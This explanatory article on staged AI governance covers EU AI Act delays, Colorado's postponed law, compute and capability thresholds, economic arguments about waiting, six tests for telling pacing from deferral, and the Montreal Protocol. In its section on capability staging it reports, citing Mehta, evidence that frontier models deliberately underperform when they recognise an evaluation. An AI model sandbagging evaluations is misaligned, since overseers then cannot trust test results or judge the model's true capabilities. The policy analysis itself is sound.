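# Staged AI Governance: How to Tell Deliberate Pacing from Deferral

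## How AI rules are staged: dates, thresholds and conditions

Staged AI governance means introducing controls on artificial intelligence step by step. The controls can be laws, in which legislators set when each duty starts, or AI companies' own policies. Some cover particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Others cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Staging gives companies time to prepare and regulators time to write guidance. It also gives a government or company a respectable way to shelve a measure it never wanted, which outsiders can find hard to distinguish from deliberate pacing for a long time.

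The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on "high-risk" systems, those the law singles out for the danger they pose to health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the technical standards that show companies how to meet them were late. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act, therefore tied the start to the arrival of standards or substitute guidance. Companies would have six months after the Commission confirmed that enough of this material existed, or twelve for AI inside regulated products. If the material never came, the duties would still start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

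On 28 August 2025, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a five-month delay to the state's AI law, moving its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*, the delay was meant to give lawmakers time to agree on amendments, which they had already failed to do that year. Only the date changed, as Mondaq's *Colorado AI Act Implementation Delayed* notes, and no duty fell due in the months between. Legislators then moved the date again and replaced the duty of care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments with disclosure requirements, Duball reports in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*.

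The European delay was better designed, though weaker than it looks. The Commission proposed that the rules start once it decided that "adequate" support existed, with two fixed dates as the latest possible start. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing, found no clear test for adequacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final amending law, dropped the condition and made those two dates the start dates.

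### Four designs

Both cases are examples of staging by date. A phased rule is a law or regulation whose duties start to apply on different, later dates. A backstop date is the latest date on which a duty can start to apply, even if the condition it depends on has not been met. The Commission's proposal had two backstop dates. A grace period is a period when a duty already applies but penalties for breaking it do not.

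EU texts use "grace period" more loosely, for an exemption. Under the amended Act, a company that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from recertifying old products, but it also rewards those that release a first unit before the deadline and then leave the design alone. Transitions can also be short. Companies whose generative AI was on the market before 2 August 2026 get four extra months to start marking its output as machine-made, while the Commission had proposed six.

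Staging by size puts duties on large companies or large models and exempts small ones. Rules for models usually measure size by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Extra duties apply above a set amount, called a compute threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used the same figure. Rules can also measure size by revenue. American labour law, for example, exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from some record-keeping.

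Staging by capability makes specified safeguards due when a model reaches a capability threshold, a set level of dangerous ability. Companies usually express this as an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has a given capability, the company will have given safeguards in place or delay until it does. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can give a novice real help toward a biological weapon until the company's security is good enough to stop thieves from copying it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote pause commitments into its early safety policies, but *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) records that the company's 2026 rewrite replaced them with roadmaps and risk reports. With capability thresholds, nobody takes on the burden of safeguards before there is a reason to. The weak point is testing, and Mehta cites evidence that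 frontier models can deliberately underperform when they recognise an evaluation.

Staging by severity starts with disclosure, the lightest duty, then adds outside audits and finally a power to block a product. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study for Governor Gavin Newsom, describes incident reporting as a first step. Developers would report harms that occur after release, with more paperwork for more serious events. The list of reportable harms would start narrow, and regulators could widen it later. Reporting need not lead to further requirements, but it gives regulators a record of actual harms from which to judge whether heavier duties are worth their cost. At the heavy end, the EU's AI Office can fine a company and withdraw or recall an AI system from the market.

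### What a threshold can measure

Staging by size or capability requires a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. They sort the candidate quantities into four kinds.

| Kind | AI example | Precedent in another field | When the figure is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Workplace-injury logs: partial exemption for firms with at most 10 employees | Before training |
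| Cost | Training compute | Air-pollution permits: 100 or 250 tons a year | Before training, as an estimate |
| Model | Score on tests of finding software vulnerabilities | Lead in children's products: 100 parts per million | After training |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU rules for very large online platforms: 45 million monthly users | After release |

A rule can usefully demand only what a developer can still do once it learns that the rule applies. A duty to vet training data, for example, does little good if the developer learns this only after releasing the model. Outsiders also need some way to check the measurement that determines whether a rule applies. They can rerun a capability test, but checking compute requires someone to monitor data centres. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered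 them, which led to widespread "null compliance".

They generally advise choosing the quantity that fits the rule's purpose. They advise against headcount and similar company-level figures, because a small firm can build a very influential model (their example is DeepSeek), while a very large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

Compute became the default measure for thresholds because it has several practical advantages, and no other candidate has all of them. Developers budget for compute, so they can estimate it before a training run starts, and there are fairly authoritative methods for counting it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a compute threshold exempts smaller training runs from the regulatory burden and lets a government ask for a risk assessment before a large run begins.

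Training compute remains a proxy, and it is becoming a weaker one. It doesn't measure how many people use a model or for what, and text and image models need very different amounts of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy gone wrong. Pre-training is the main early stage of building a language model, and regulators first decided which models to cover by how much compute this stage used. Since then, reinforcement learning, a different type of training, and test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, have become more important. A developer can increase test-time compute on a finished model and get better results without adding to the training total. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys existing compute thresholds, finds none that attaches a duty to running a model.

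### Gaming and ageing

Although most risks rise smoothly, a threshold changes a developer's obligations abruptly. A training run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations and one of 1.01 × 10^25 should produce models of nearly equal ability, but only the larger run triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk. A developer near the threshold therefore has a reason to stop just below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways to avoid a threshold: distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), fine-tuning an existing model, and spreading a run across reporting boundaries. In the three jurisdictions it examines, regulators rely on figures that companies report and have no independent technical means of checking them.

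Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated, in two ways. Training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, enough to cover the gap between the European and Californian thresholds. A threshold that covers only frontier models today will soon cover ordinary ones. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so models with abilities that worry regulators now will later fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold fixes the first problem but worsens the second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes compute thresholds as triggers for a pause, would let regulators revise them quickly, but acknowledges that this leaves open how an expert panel should choose the new threshold.

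Experts disagree widely about where to set a compute threshold and whether to have one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which specify thresholds. Their thresholds for prohibiting a training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and those for licensing or monitoring one range from 10^22 to 10^25, a thousandfold spread in each case. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers favour compute thresholds if governments execute them well, some would avoid them as poor proxies, and others would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to the risk.

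Bommasani and colleagues take a position close to the last of these. They conclude that compute should not be the only metric and works best as an initial filter, an easy way to find models that need closer examination. Tests of dangerous abilities and figures on actual use fit the purpose of safety rules better, but there is no agreement on which tests to trust, and developers of openly released models may not know who uses them. They also want a way to replace whichever metric is chosen, as well as to update its threshold. The AI Act already partly does this by letting regulators also consider the size of the training data, test results or a reach of 10,000 registered business users, and by letting a scientific panel flag a risky model that falls below every numerical threshold.

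### A threshold that tightens in a surge

Mehta would go further and have the requirements move with the speed of progress. His model is Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, under which supervisors can make banks build up extra capital during a credit boom. In Mehta's version the buffers are safety measures on models that companies use internally: isolation from networks, restrictions on tools, caps on the speed of deployment, audits. They tighten when capabilities surge and relax when progress slows. The gauge, a Capability Surge Index, starts from a quantity he names effective compute-at-risk:

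ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is a model's effective training compute, A its autonomy and R its reach into other systems. A and R are scaled from 0 to 1 relative to the sector's most autonomous and most widely deployed models, respectively. The index tracks the recent growth of this product across the sector's most important companies. It also includes two faster signals: models crossing danger levels declared in advance, and how quickly scores on tests of autonomous work are changing. A public coordinator must respond openly to the index but can decide how far to tighten the rules.

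Mehta argues against fixed lines because companies plan around them, as banks did, whereas it is harder to time a release around a moving requirement. That seems right, but it is less certain that the index would register a surge. A and R are relative, so the most autonomous model scores 1 for autonomy however able it becomes. Among the leaders, growth in ECAR would therefore mostly reflect growth in compute, which is the old proxy. Detecting a surge would depend mostly on the two faster signals.

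He acknowledges the other gaps. Companies would have reason to game the scores, much as banks chose flattering assumptions when assessing their own risks. AI has no balance sheet to audit, no market that continuously reprices a company's risk, and no lender of last resort if the buffers fail. The sector-wide measurements do not exist yet, and neither of the two American agencies he proposes for the job has a mandate to demand incident reports.

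### Pacing, pause and deferral

Pacing means choosing the speed of AI development so that safety work and oversight can keep up, without stopping it. A pause halts a defined activity, such as training or release, for a time or until some condition holds. Deferral means postponing a governance measure without anything that makes later action more likely or better. A delayed rule is not always a deferral, since the time may be used to develop standards that make the rule workable. Colorado's delay is closer to deferral, though legislators used the time to write a lighter law.

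Pacing proposals usually target capability research, which is work meant to make future models more capable, as distinct from safety research or serving customers. They are motivated by concern about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, at the extreme without human involvement. In these proposals, a waiting period is a time after training in which a new model may not be used for capability research. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access.

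The word "pacing" has an older use in law. In 2011 the legal scholar Gary Marchant described a pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the rules for it. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) applies the idea to the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 draft addressed systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. Then ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and legislators were still arguing over frontier models in the last weeks of negotiation. The article describes two remedies. Governments can speed up oversight, for example by letting the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses without a full new law, though with some loss of democratic scrutiny. Or they can slow the technology, as a March 2023 open letter urged in calling for a moratorium on training models more powerful than GPT-4.

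Acting fast has its own difficulty, known as Collingridge's dilemma. According to Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a technology is easiest to shape before anyone fully knows its consequences, and hard to control once they are visible and the technology is entrenched. Staging is a way to cope with both problems by imposing light duties while little is known and heavier ones as evidence comes in. It fails if the heavier duties never arrive. Liu, who writes about AI-driven robots, offers a usable standard for whether a government has responded at all. A government has responded if it has changed an enforceable obligation, opened a formal review, activated a funded programme or delivered material support, but not if it has only made public statements or held preliminary consultations.

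The effect of a year's delay depends on how much the technology changes in that year. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from the end of that year, though a later correction cut recent values by up to a fifth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, the task length would double about four times during the sixteen-month delay to the first of the EU's high-risk duties.

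## The case for moving gradually, the case against, and six tests

Delaying an AI rule is worthwhile if regulators learn something useful during the delay and can still act on what they learn. Most of the dispute over gradual regulation is about these two conditions. Economists have argued about both since the 1970s, often in environmental policy, and writers on AI policy draw a good deal on their work.

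### Waiting in order to learn

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, thinks the best response to the pacing problem is often to wait. He bases his case on the real option, a concept from finance that means a company's right, but not obligation, to make an investment later. A company that delays building a factory can first see how demand develops, and that chance is worth money. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a similar option, since they can regulate now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. He concludes that any estimate of a new rule's value should subtract the value of the flexibility it uses up.

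He thinks AI is still governed during the wait. He counts more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level, and also points to consumer protection law, product recalls and court cases on algorithmic discrimination. He concedes that flexibility for regulators means legal uncertainty for companies, some of which would rather have a clear federal rule than a string of lawsuits.

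Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, who study technology regulation at Oxford and the Technical University of Munich, share his worry about ignorance. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, they recall that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities feared passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. AI regulators could be making the same kind of mistake. But the two scholars reject waiting, which they compare to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. Doing nothing is also a decision, because people keep building and using the technology in the meantime. They propose passing rules and planning from the start to gather evidence and revise them.

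They admit that this is hard. Political agreement on a rule takes effort, and institutions prefer stability, so rules tend to survive even when new evidence counts against them. That supports Rinehart's case a little, since a bad rule that nobody can remove does harm beyond the money spent complying with it. But a political system that struggles to revise a rule will also struggle to pass one later, which weakens his case. An investor can exercise a financial option at will, while a regulator who wants to use a "regulatory option" may need a legislative majority, trained staff and a budget, and may have none of them when the time comes. Rinehart's argument is strongest where an agency already has the legal power and is choosing when to use it, and much weaker where nobody has that power yet.

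### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Environmental economists developed a related idea, quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD credits the concept to Henry and to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). For example, waiting a year to dam a valley keeps the option to build, while building the dam destroys the valley permanently. The builder should therefore demand a larger expected gain than a simple cost-benefit comparison would suggest.

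In AI policy, this argument supports opposite conclusions depending on which act is irreversible. If a law can't be undone once passed, governments should wait before legislating, but if a technology can't be withdrawn once it spreads, they should regulate early to hold it back. Both can be true at once. The OECD points out that policy costs can be irreversible too, as when a company buys equipment that has only one use.

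*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models the second case mathematically. In the model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

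Society starts with some probability μ that the disaster is coming, and revises it as time passes without one:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Here λ is the rate at which the disaster would arrive if there is one. Suppose μ starts at 50% and λ is 10% a year. After ten quiet years, μ has fallen to about 27%. A sector should adopt the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

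The left side is the immediate gain. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. μλ is the chance that disaster strikes at this moment, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracketed term is what a stuck sector loses, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the continuing net damage from the new one. δ measures the damage in that sector, the two g's are the technologies' growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The authors assume that δ is at least as large as α, so after a disaster the new technology does at least as much harm as good.

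As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows, so more sectors meet the condition, starting with the least dangerous. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. More surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly beyond the near term. Its potential damage grows along with its abilities, and a short delay gives up only a small share of such large future gains.

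Without regulation, companies adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with taxes set sector by sector. If that is impossible, they suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. Their paper therefore supports gradual *adoption*, with restrictions that are tightest at the start and loosen as evidence of safety comes in. People also cite it in favour of gradual regulation, but most staged AI rules do the opposite, starting with light duties and adding heavier ones later.

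The result also depends on the model's assumption that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption, which Hanemann (1985) calls "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. Gans (2024) disputes it for AI in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms show up only when people use the technology.

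A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 a year and, if it is harmful, damage of 4 a year. A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt it only if the probability of harm were below 25%. Now suppose the probability is 30%, but a year of full use would reveal whether AI is harmful. The first year has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. There is also a 70% chance that AI proves harmless and brings a benefit of 1 in the second year, which is worth 0.63 today if next year's benefits are discounted by 10%. The total is 0.43, so the planner should adopt AI now and withdraw it if it proves harmful.

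The calculation works only if withdrawal is possible. Gans compares each of four situations with a world in which nobody learns anything. An optimist here is a planner who would expect AI to do more good than harm even without further evidence.

| How regulators learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through real-world use | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down; pessimists may speed up |
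| Through tests and time | No change | Optimists should slow down; no change for pessimists |

Lab learning suits drugs and building codes, where test results carry over to real life. It works less well for products that change how people behave. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but have wide effects once many people use it.

Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he compares to the harms of earlier information technology. His argument does not apply as well to catastrophes. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed during the debate over an earlier California safety bill that ideally nobody will ever have real-world evidence of such an event. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the first clear evidence could be an attack, so testing before release is the only tolerable way to learn. Project Syndicate's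 *The Right Way to Regulate AI* suggests a middle course of running more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

The two models therefore fit different harms, and a single schedule for "AI" will suit some of those harms badly. In both models, time is valuable only if it brings information. Gans adds that a government that chooses to delay needs policies to make sure the learning happens.

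### First steps that build support

Another argument for moving gradually is about power more than knowledge. California and the European Union mostly began with support for clean energy industries and turned to carbon pricing later, although many economists have long regarded a carbon price as the cheapest way to cut emissions. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, argue that this order was politically effective because the early measures lowered the cost of the technology that stricter rules would require and created businesses that stood to gain from further climate policy. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step*, an article on an environmental law blog, uses the political scientist Nina Kelsey's term "green spiral" for the result, in which a growing clean energy industry supports more ambitious policy and that policy makes the industry grow further.

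Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, turn the idea into a general model, with examples from Germany and California. An earlier version, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, argues that when something such as cost or organised opposition blocks a stricter policy, policymakers should choose a first measure that weakens that barrier. On this view, policymakers should judge a first step by how it affects the chances of the second.

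Sequencing can go wrong. Meckling and colleagues warn that companies may collect excessive profits from early support and that countries may lock themselves into the wrong technology. Legal Planet adds that subsidies become more expensive as the groups that receive them grow. The interest group that a first step creates will defend that step, whether or not it still leads to further steps.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, apply this approach to AI. They propose two years of groundwork and local pilot projects, two years in which duties become mandatory for high-risk uses such as automated political advertising, and two years to extend those duties to medium-risk uses. After that, governance would consist of continuous revision. They reason that agencies currently lack technical skill, that companies will resist, that systemic risks do not yet get much public attention,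 and that rules written without the people they affect lack legitimacy. The early stages are meant to ease all these problems, but the paper offers no test of whether they would. Sahoo and Chhawacharia also concede that their framework has limited means of compelling powerful companies.

The climate comparison is also weaker than it seems, because early climate policy helped an industry that competes with fossil fuels, while a light reporting duty for AI developers creates no similar competitor. The duty may create business for auditors, testers and security firms that would profit from stricter rules, but their customers are the AI companies. The argument about capacity applies better to AI, because an early reporting duty gives an agency practice as well as a record of harms.

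### Why the later step may never come

Promises of later action have a weakness that economists call time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government's best plan can stop being the best by the time it has to be carried out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from living on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build flood defences there. Once houses stand on the plain, however, building defences becomes the sensible choice. People can foresee this, so they build houses there despite the announcement.

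An AI company that promises to halt at a capability threshold is in a similar position. The promise demands little of the company at first. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the company has paid for the training, customers want the product, and a competitor, perhaps a Chinese one, may be close behind. The usual remedy is to take the later decision away from whoever will be tempted to break the promise, for instance by passing a law that takes effect automatically or giving the decision to an independent agency.

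A company or government that binds itself to a promise can't act on what it learns later, and the chance to learn was what made delay attractive. Breaking a promise is sometimes right because the evidence has changed. It helps to ask whether the reason for the change was foreseeable when the promise was made. Commercial pressure nearly always was, unlike a discovery that the supposed danger does not exist.

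Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a further problem, in which the policymaker's ability to act shrinks while she learns. He accepts Gans's premise that most learning about AI comes from use. But use makes the industry grow, and a larger industry has more voting employees, more campaign money, jobs in more electoral districts, and often a more appealing public message. By the time the policymaker knows which rule is best, the industry may be able to block it. He cites cryptocurrency as a warning, because its companies became the largest political contributors in the 2024 US election cycle. Early companies can also lobby for standards that suit their own technology, which pushes later ones to copy it.

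He does not call for governments to write detailed rules at once, since nobody yet knows what those should be. One of his remedies is to decide early who will have authority over AI, by creating an agency or choosing an existing one. Another is to keep the parts of the industry that have the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public sympathy. He acknowledges that the industry may capture the agency. Still, the first remedy fits the case for learning unusually well, because a government can assign authority before it knows how to use it. Doing so would also provide a regulator able to exercise Rinehart's option, which otherwise lacks one.

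Another worry is that a small step reduces the pressure to do more. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) lists 12 arguments that accept climate change as real but justify doing little about it. They fall into four groups: someone else should act first, modest measures will do, action would cost too much, or it is already too late. The second group includes ambitious targets without the means to reach them and a preference for purely voluntary policies. Lamb and colleagues argue that such measures draw attention away from stronger ones.

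Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, replies that insisting on transformation can also cause delay, by blocking modest measures that were feasible. He says it is an empirical question whether small steps displace large ones, and some may help the large ones along, as household-scale solar power appears to be doing for energy systems. Even a target without legal force can be useful if investors, insurers or social movements hold the company or government to it. Neither article measures how often small steps displace large ones, so a small step should not be presumed to help or hinder larger ones.

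The other groups of arguments that Lamb and colleagues identify have close counterparts in AI policy, including "others should go first". In the climate debate, they found a carmaker's board member who wanted agriculture included before transport paid a carbon price, while the Irish Farmers Association pointed to cars. "Policy perfectionism", their term for excessive caution about going further than the public will support, resembles a demand that lawmakers wait for a definition of AI that nobody objects to. But recognising a standard argument does not refute it. Lamb and colleagues say that these arguments often contain some truth and that people may make them in good faith. They also drew up the list from their own expertise, then refined it with legislative testimony and media reports, so it helps readers recognise the arguments but is little evidence of their effect. Caution in using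 the list matters more in AI, because experts still disagree about how large some of the dangers are.

Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, propose judging whether someone intends to delay by examining the person or organisation making the argument rather than the argument itself. In the studies they review, researchers mostly rely on interests, behaviour and track record: who pays the speaker, whether the speaker's investments or votes match the rhetoric, and what the speaker did before. Lamb and Mattila recommend stating the conclusion as a degree of confidence, such as "likely" or "unlikely", because nobody can observe a motive directly.

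### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose an AI system has a 0.2 probability of causing harm worth 100, and a rule that costs 10 would prevent all of it. Acting now is therefore worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10.

Suppose instead that the government waits a year and then knows for certain whether the harm is real. If it is not, the government saves the cost of the rule. If it is, a share L of the harm can no longer be prevented, so the rule prevents 100 × (1 − L) and still costs 10, for a net gain of 90 − 100L. The harm is real with probability 0.2, so the expected gain from waiting is 18 − 20L if the government is sure to pass the rule when needed. But it may not follow through, and if it passes the rule with only probability q once the harm proves real, the expected gain is q(18 − 20L).

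With L = 0 and q = 1, waiting is worth 18, which is 8 more than acting now, because there is an 80% chance of saving the 10 that the rule costs. This is the large option value that Rinehart has in mind. With L = 0.2 and q = 0.6, waiting is worth 8.4 and that advantage disappears. The government can also spend 2 on a first stage, such as a reporting duty, and then wait. The table compares several versions.

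| Choice | Share of harm lost, L | Chance of follow-through, q | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | n/a | n/a | 10 |
| Wait without a first stage | 0.2 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| First stage that improves both | 0.1 | 0.9 | 12.4 |
| First stage that improves only follow-through | 0.2 | 0.9 | 10.6 |
| First stage that only limits the harm | 0.1 | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| First stage that changes neither | 0.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
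| First stage that limits the harm but relieves pressure | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6 |

The best choice and the worst ones are all gradual. A good first stage beats immediate action, but a first stage that changes nothing is worse than openly waiting, because it subtracts 2 from the payoff and adds nothing. With these numbers, follow-through matters most. A stage that limits the harm but leaves q at 0.6 is worth less than no stage at all. That stage would match acting now only if q reached 0.75.

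People who agree about politics can still disagree about whether to wait. If the probability of harm is 0.15 instead of 0.2, plain waiting is worth 6.3 and acting now is worth only 5. The two are equal at about 0.17. Advocates of patience and their critics probably disagree in part about the probability of harm.

The example ignores the possibility that a rule written today, with less knowledge, may work less well than one written next year, which favours waiting. It also ignores the possibility that a government that acts now might repeal the rule if the danger proves imaginary and recover part of the cost, which favours acting. It assumes that the year's learning is perfect and, contrary to Gans, that it does not depend on how many people use the system. The chance of follow-through is fixed, although a public disaster would probably raise it and a year of industry growth would probably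 lower it. The calculation also treats a 20% chance of losing 100 as no worse than a certain loss of 20, which is hard to accept if the harm is a catastrophe. Finally, it ends after one year, while real governments can postpone a rule repeatedly as L keeps growing.

### Six tests

People outside a government or company cannot observe L or q, but they can observe things that affect these quantities. The six tests below are this reference's own synthesis of the arguments above. They are meant to distinguish a step toward action from a deferral. They do not settle whether the action is wise, since a step can pass all six and still lead to a bad rule. A deferral can also turn out well because the danger never existed.

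| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Next step | Does a date or an observable condition determine when the next step is due, and who judges whether it has arrived? |
| Default | What happens if nobody acts? |
| Use of time | Is the work that justifies the delay funded and under way? |
| Present effect | Does anything change now? |
| Outside check | Can others verify what the company or government claims? |
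| Record | Did it keep earlier steps when they fell due, and which way did revisions go? |

The next-step test follows from the case for learning. Someone who wants more evidence before acting should be able to say what evidence would be enough, and Transformer suggests doubting the sincerity of those who call for "evidence-based" policy but refuse to name concrete triggers. Who judges also matters, because a company that decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold has the conflict of interest that Kydland and Prescott's argument predicts. But precision can mislead. Colorado's delayed law always had an exact start date, and legislators kept moving it. A vague condition may also be honest if nobody yet knows how to measure the danger.

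Defaults matter because inaction is easy. If a duty starts unless legislators vote to stop it, opponents have to win a vote, whereas if it starts only when an official declares the conditions met, they only have to keep the official from deciding. This is why a backstop date is valuable. But a strict default can force a rule into effect before anyone can comply with it, which gives opponents their best argument for a last-minute postponement. The lack of a default does not prove deferral, since a determined government can act without one.

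Time is well used if it produces the missing knowledge or capacity. Good evidence would be a budget, named staff, a testing programme or published drafts of a technical standard. A busy committee is weaker evidence, because its work may not address the question that supposedly justified the delay. The test can be too harsh, because if Gans is right about a particular harm, regulators may learn a lot from ordinary use without a dedicated programme, provided somebody collects the reports.

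The test of present effect is whether a first stage does anything about the harm or only imposes costs. Useful effects include better security, earlier warning of incidents, or a new agency with the power to demand documents. This is the easiest test to pass for show, because even paperwork changes something. A visible first step may even make a second less likely by persuading the public that someone has dealt with the problem. But a rule that applies only in two years may already be working if companies are redesigning their products to meet it.

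Outsiders need access to check any of this. Rinehart thinks detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, and detection by the developer alone gives the public little to rely on. An outside check can still be shallow, for example when the company chooses the auditor, the questions and the documents. A company may also have a good reason not to publish, since full details of a test for biological weapons skills could help someone build such a weapon. In that field, confidential review by a competent agency may be better than open publication.

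The record test follows Lamb and Mattila's advice to look at track records. Past behaviour is probably the best available evidence about q, especially when an organisation kept a promise after it became burdensome. Keeping an easy promise is weak evidence. Honest learning should sometimes lead to stricter rules and sometimes to looser ones, so a long series of revisions that all loosen the rules suggests pressure. Such a series could also reflect a run of good news about the danger, so it has to be judged alongside the published reasons. The test also favours organisations that have promised little, because they have had fewer commitments to break.

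## Two older phase-ins with known outcomes

AI rules are too recent to show whether the six tests predict anything. Two older environmental policies are a better trial because both began with a dated timetable and we know how both turned out. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they cut it faster than they had promised. In 1990 California ordered carmakers to start selling electric cars, but it postponed the requirement several times.

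### A timetable that got shorter

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and cleaning solvents. In 1974 scientists discovered that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet radiation. A British team found a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

The first steps were mild. The original treaty required countries to hold their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from July 1993 and by 50% from July 1998 (reprinted in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). Halons, used in fire extinguishers, faced only a freeze. Mario Molina, one of the scientists behind the 1974 discovery, and Durwood Zaelke later wrote that the treaty aimed at "starting, then strengthening,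 protective action" (quoted in IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer*, 2026). Although they wrote this thirty years afterwards, the treaty's preamble already gave elimination as the ultimate objective.

The member governments agreed in London in June 1990 to end CFC production by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date forward to 1996, with exceptions for essential uses. The table compares the three schedules with actual American production, calculated from the UN data in Seattle Central College's *US Production of Group I CFCs*. All figures are percentages of the 1986 level.

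| Year | Limit set in 1987 | Limit set in London | Limit set in Copenhagen | US production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 80 (from July) | 100 | 100 | 41 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 | 11 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 | under 1 |
| 1998 | 50 (from July) | 15 | 0 | under 1 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 | n/a |

As the London column shows, UNEP's *Annex I* of 1990 dropped the 20% cut due in 1993 but tightened every later limit. An observer who looked only at the next deadline would have called this a retreat. The text also committed governments to review the schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding it up, and they did. The Copenhagen text, UNEP's *Annex I* of 1992, sets the 1996 end date.

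Worldwide annual production of all the chemicals under the treaty, weighted by how much ozone each destroys, fell from over 1.8 million tonnes in 1987 to about 45,000 in 2010, according to UNEP's *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone Protection* (2012). The ozone layer responds slowly. In *Facts and figures on ozone protection*, UNEP expects it to return to 1980 levels around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep complying.

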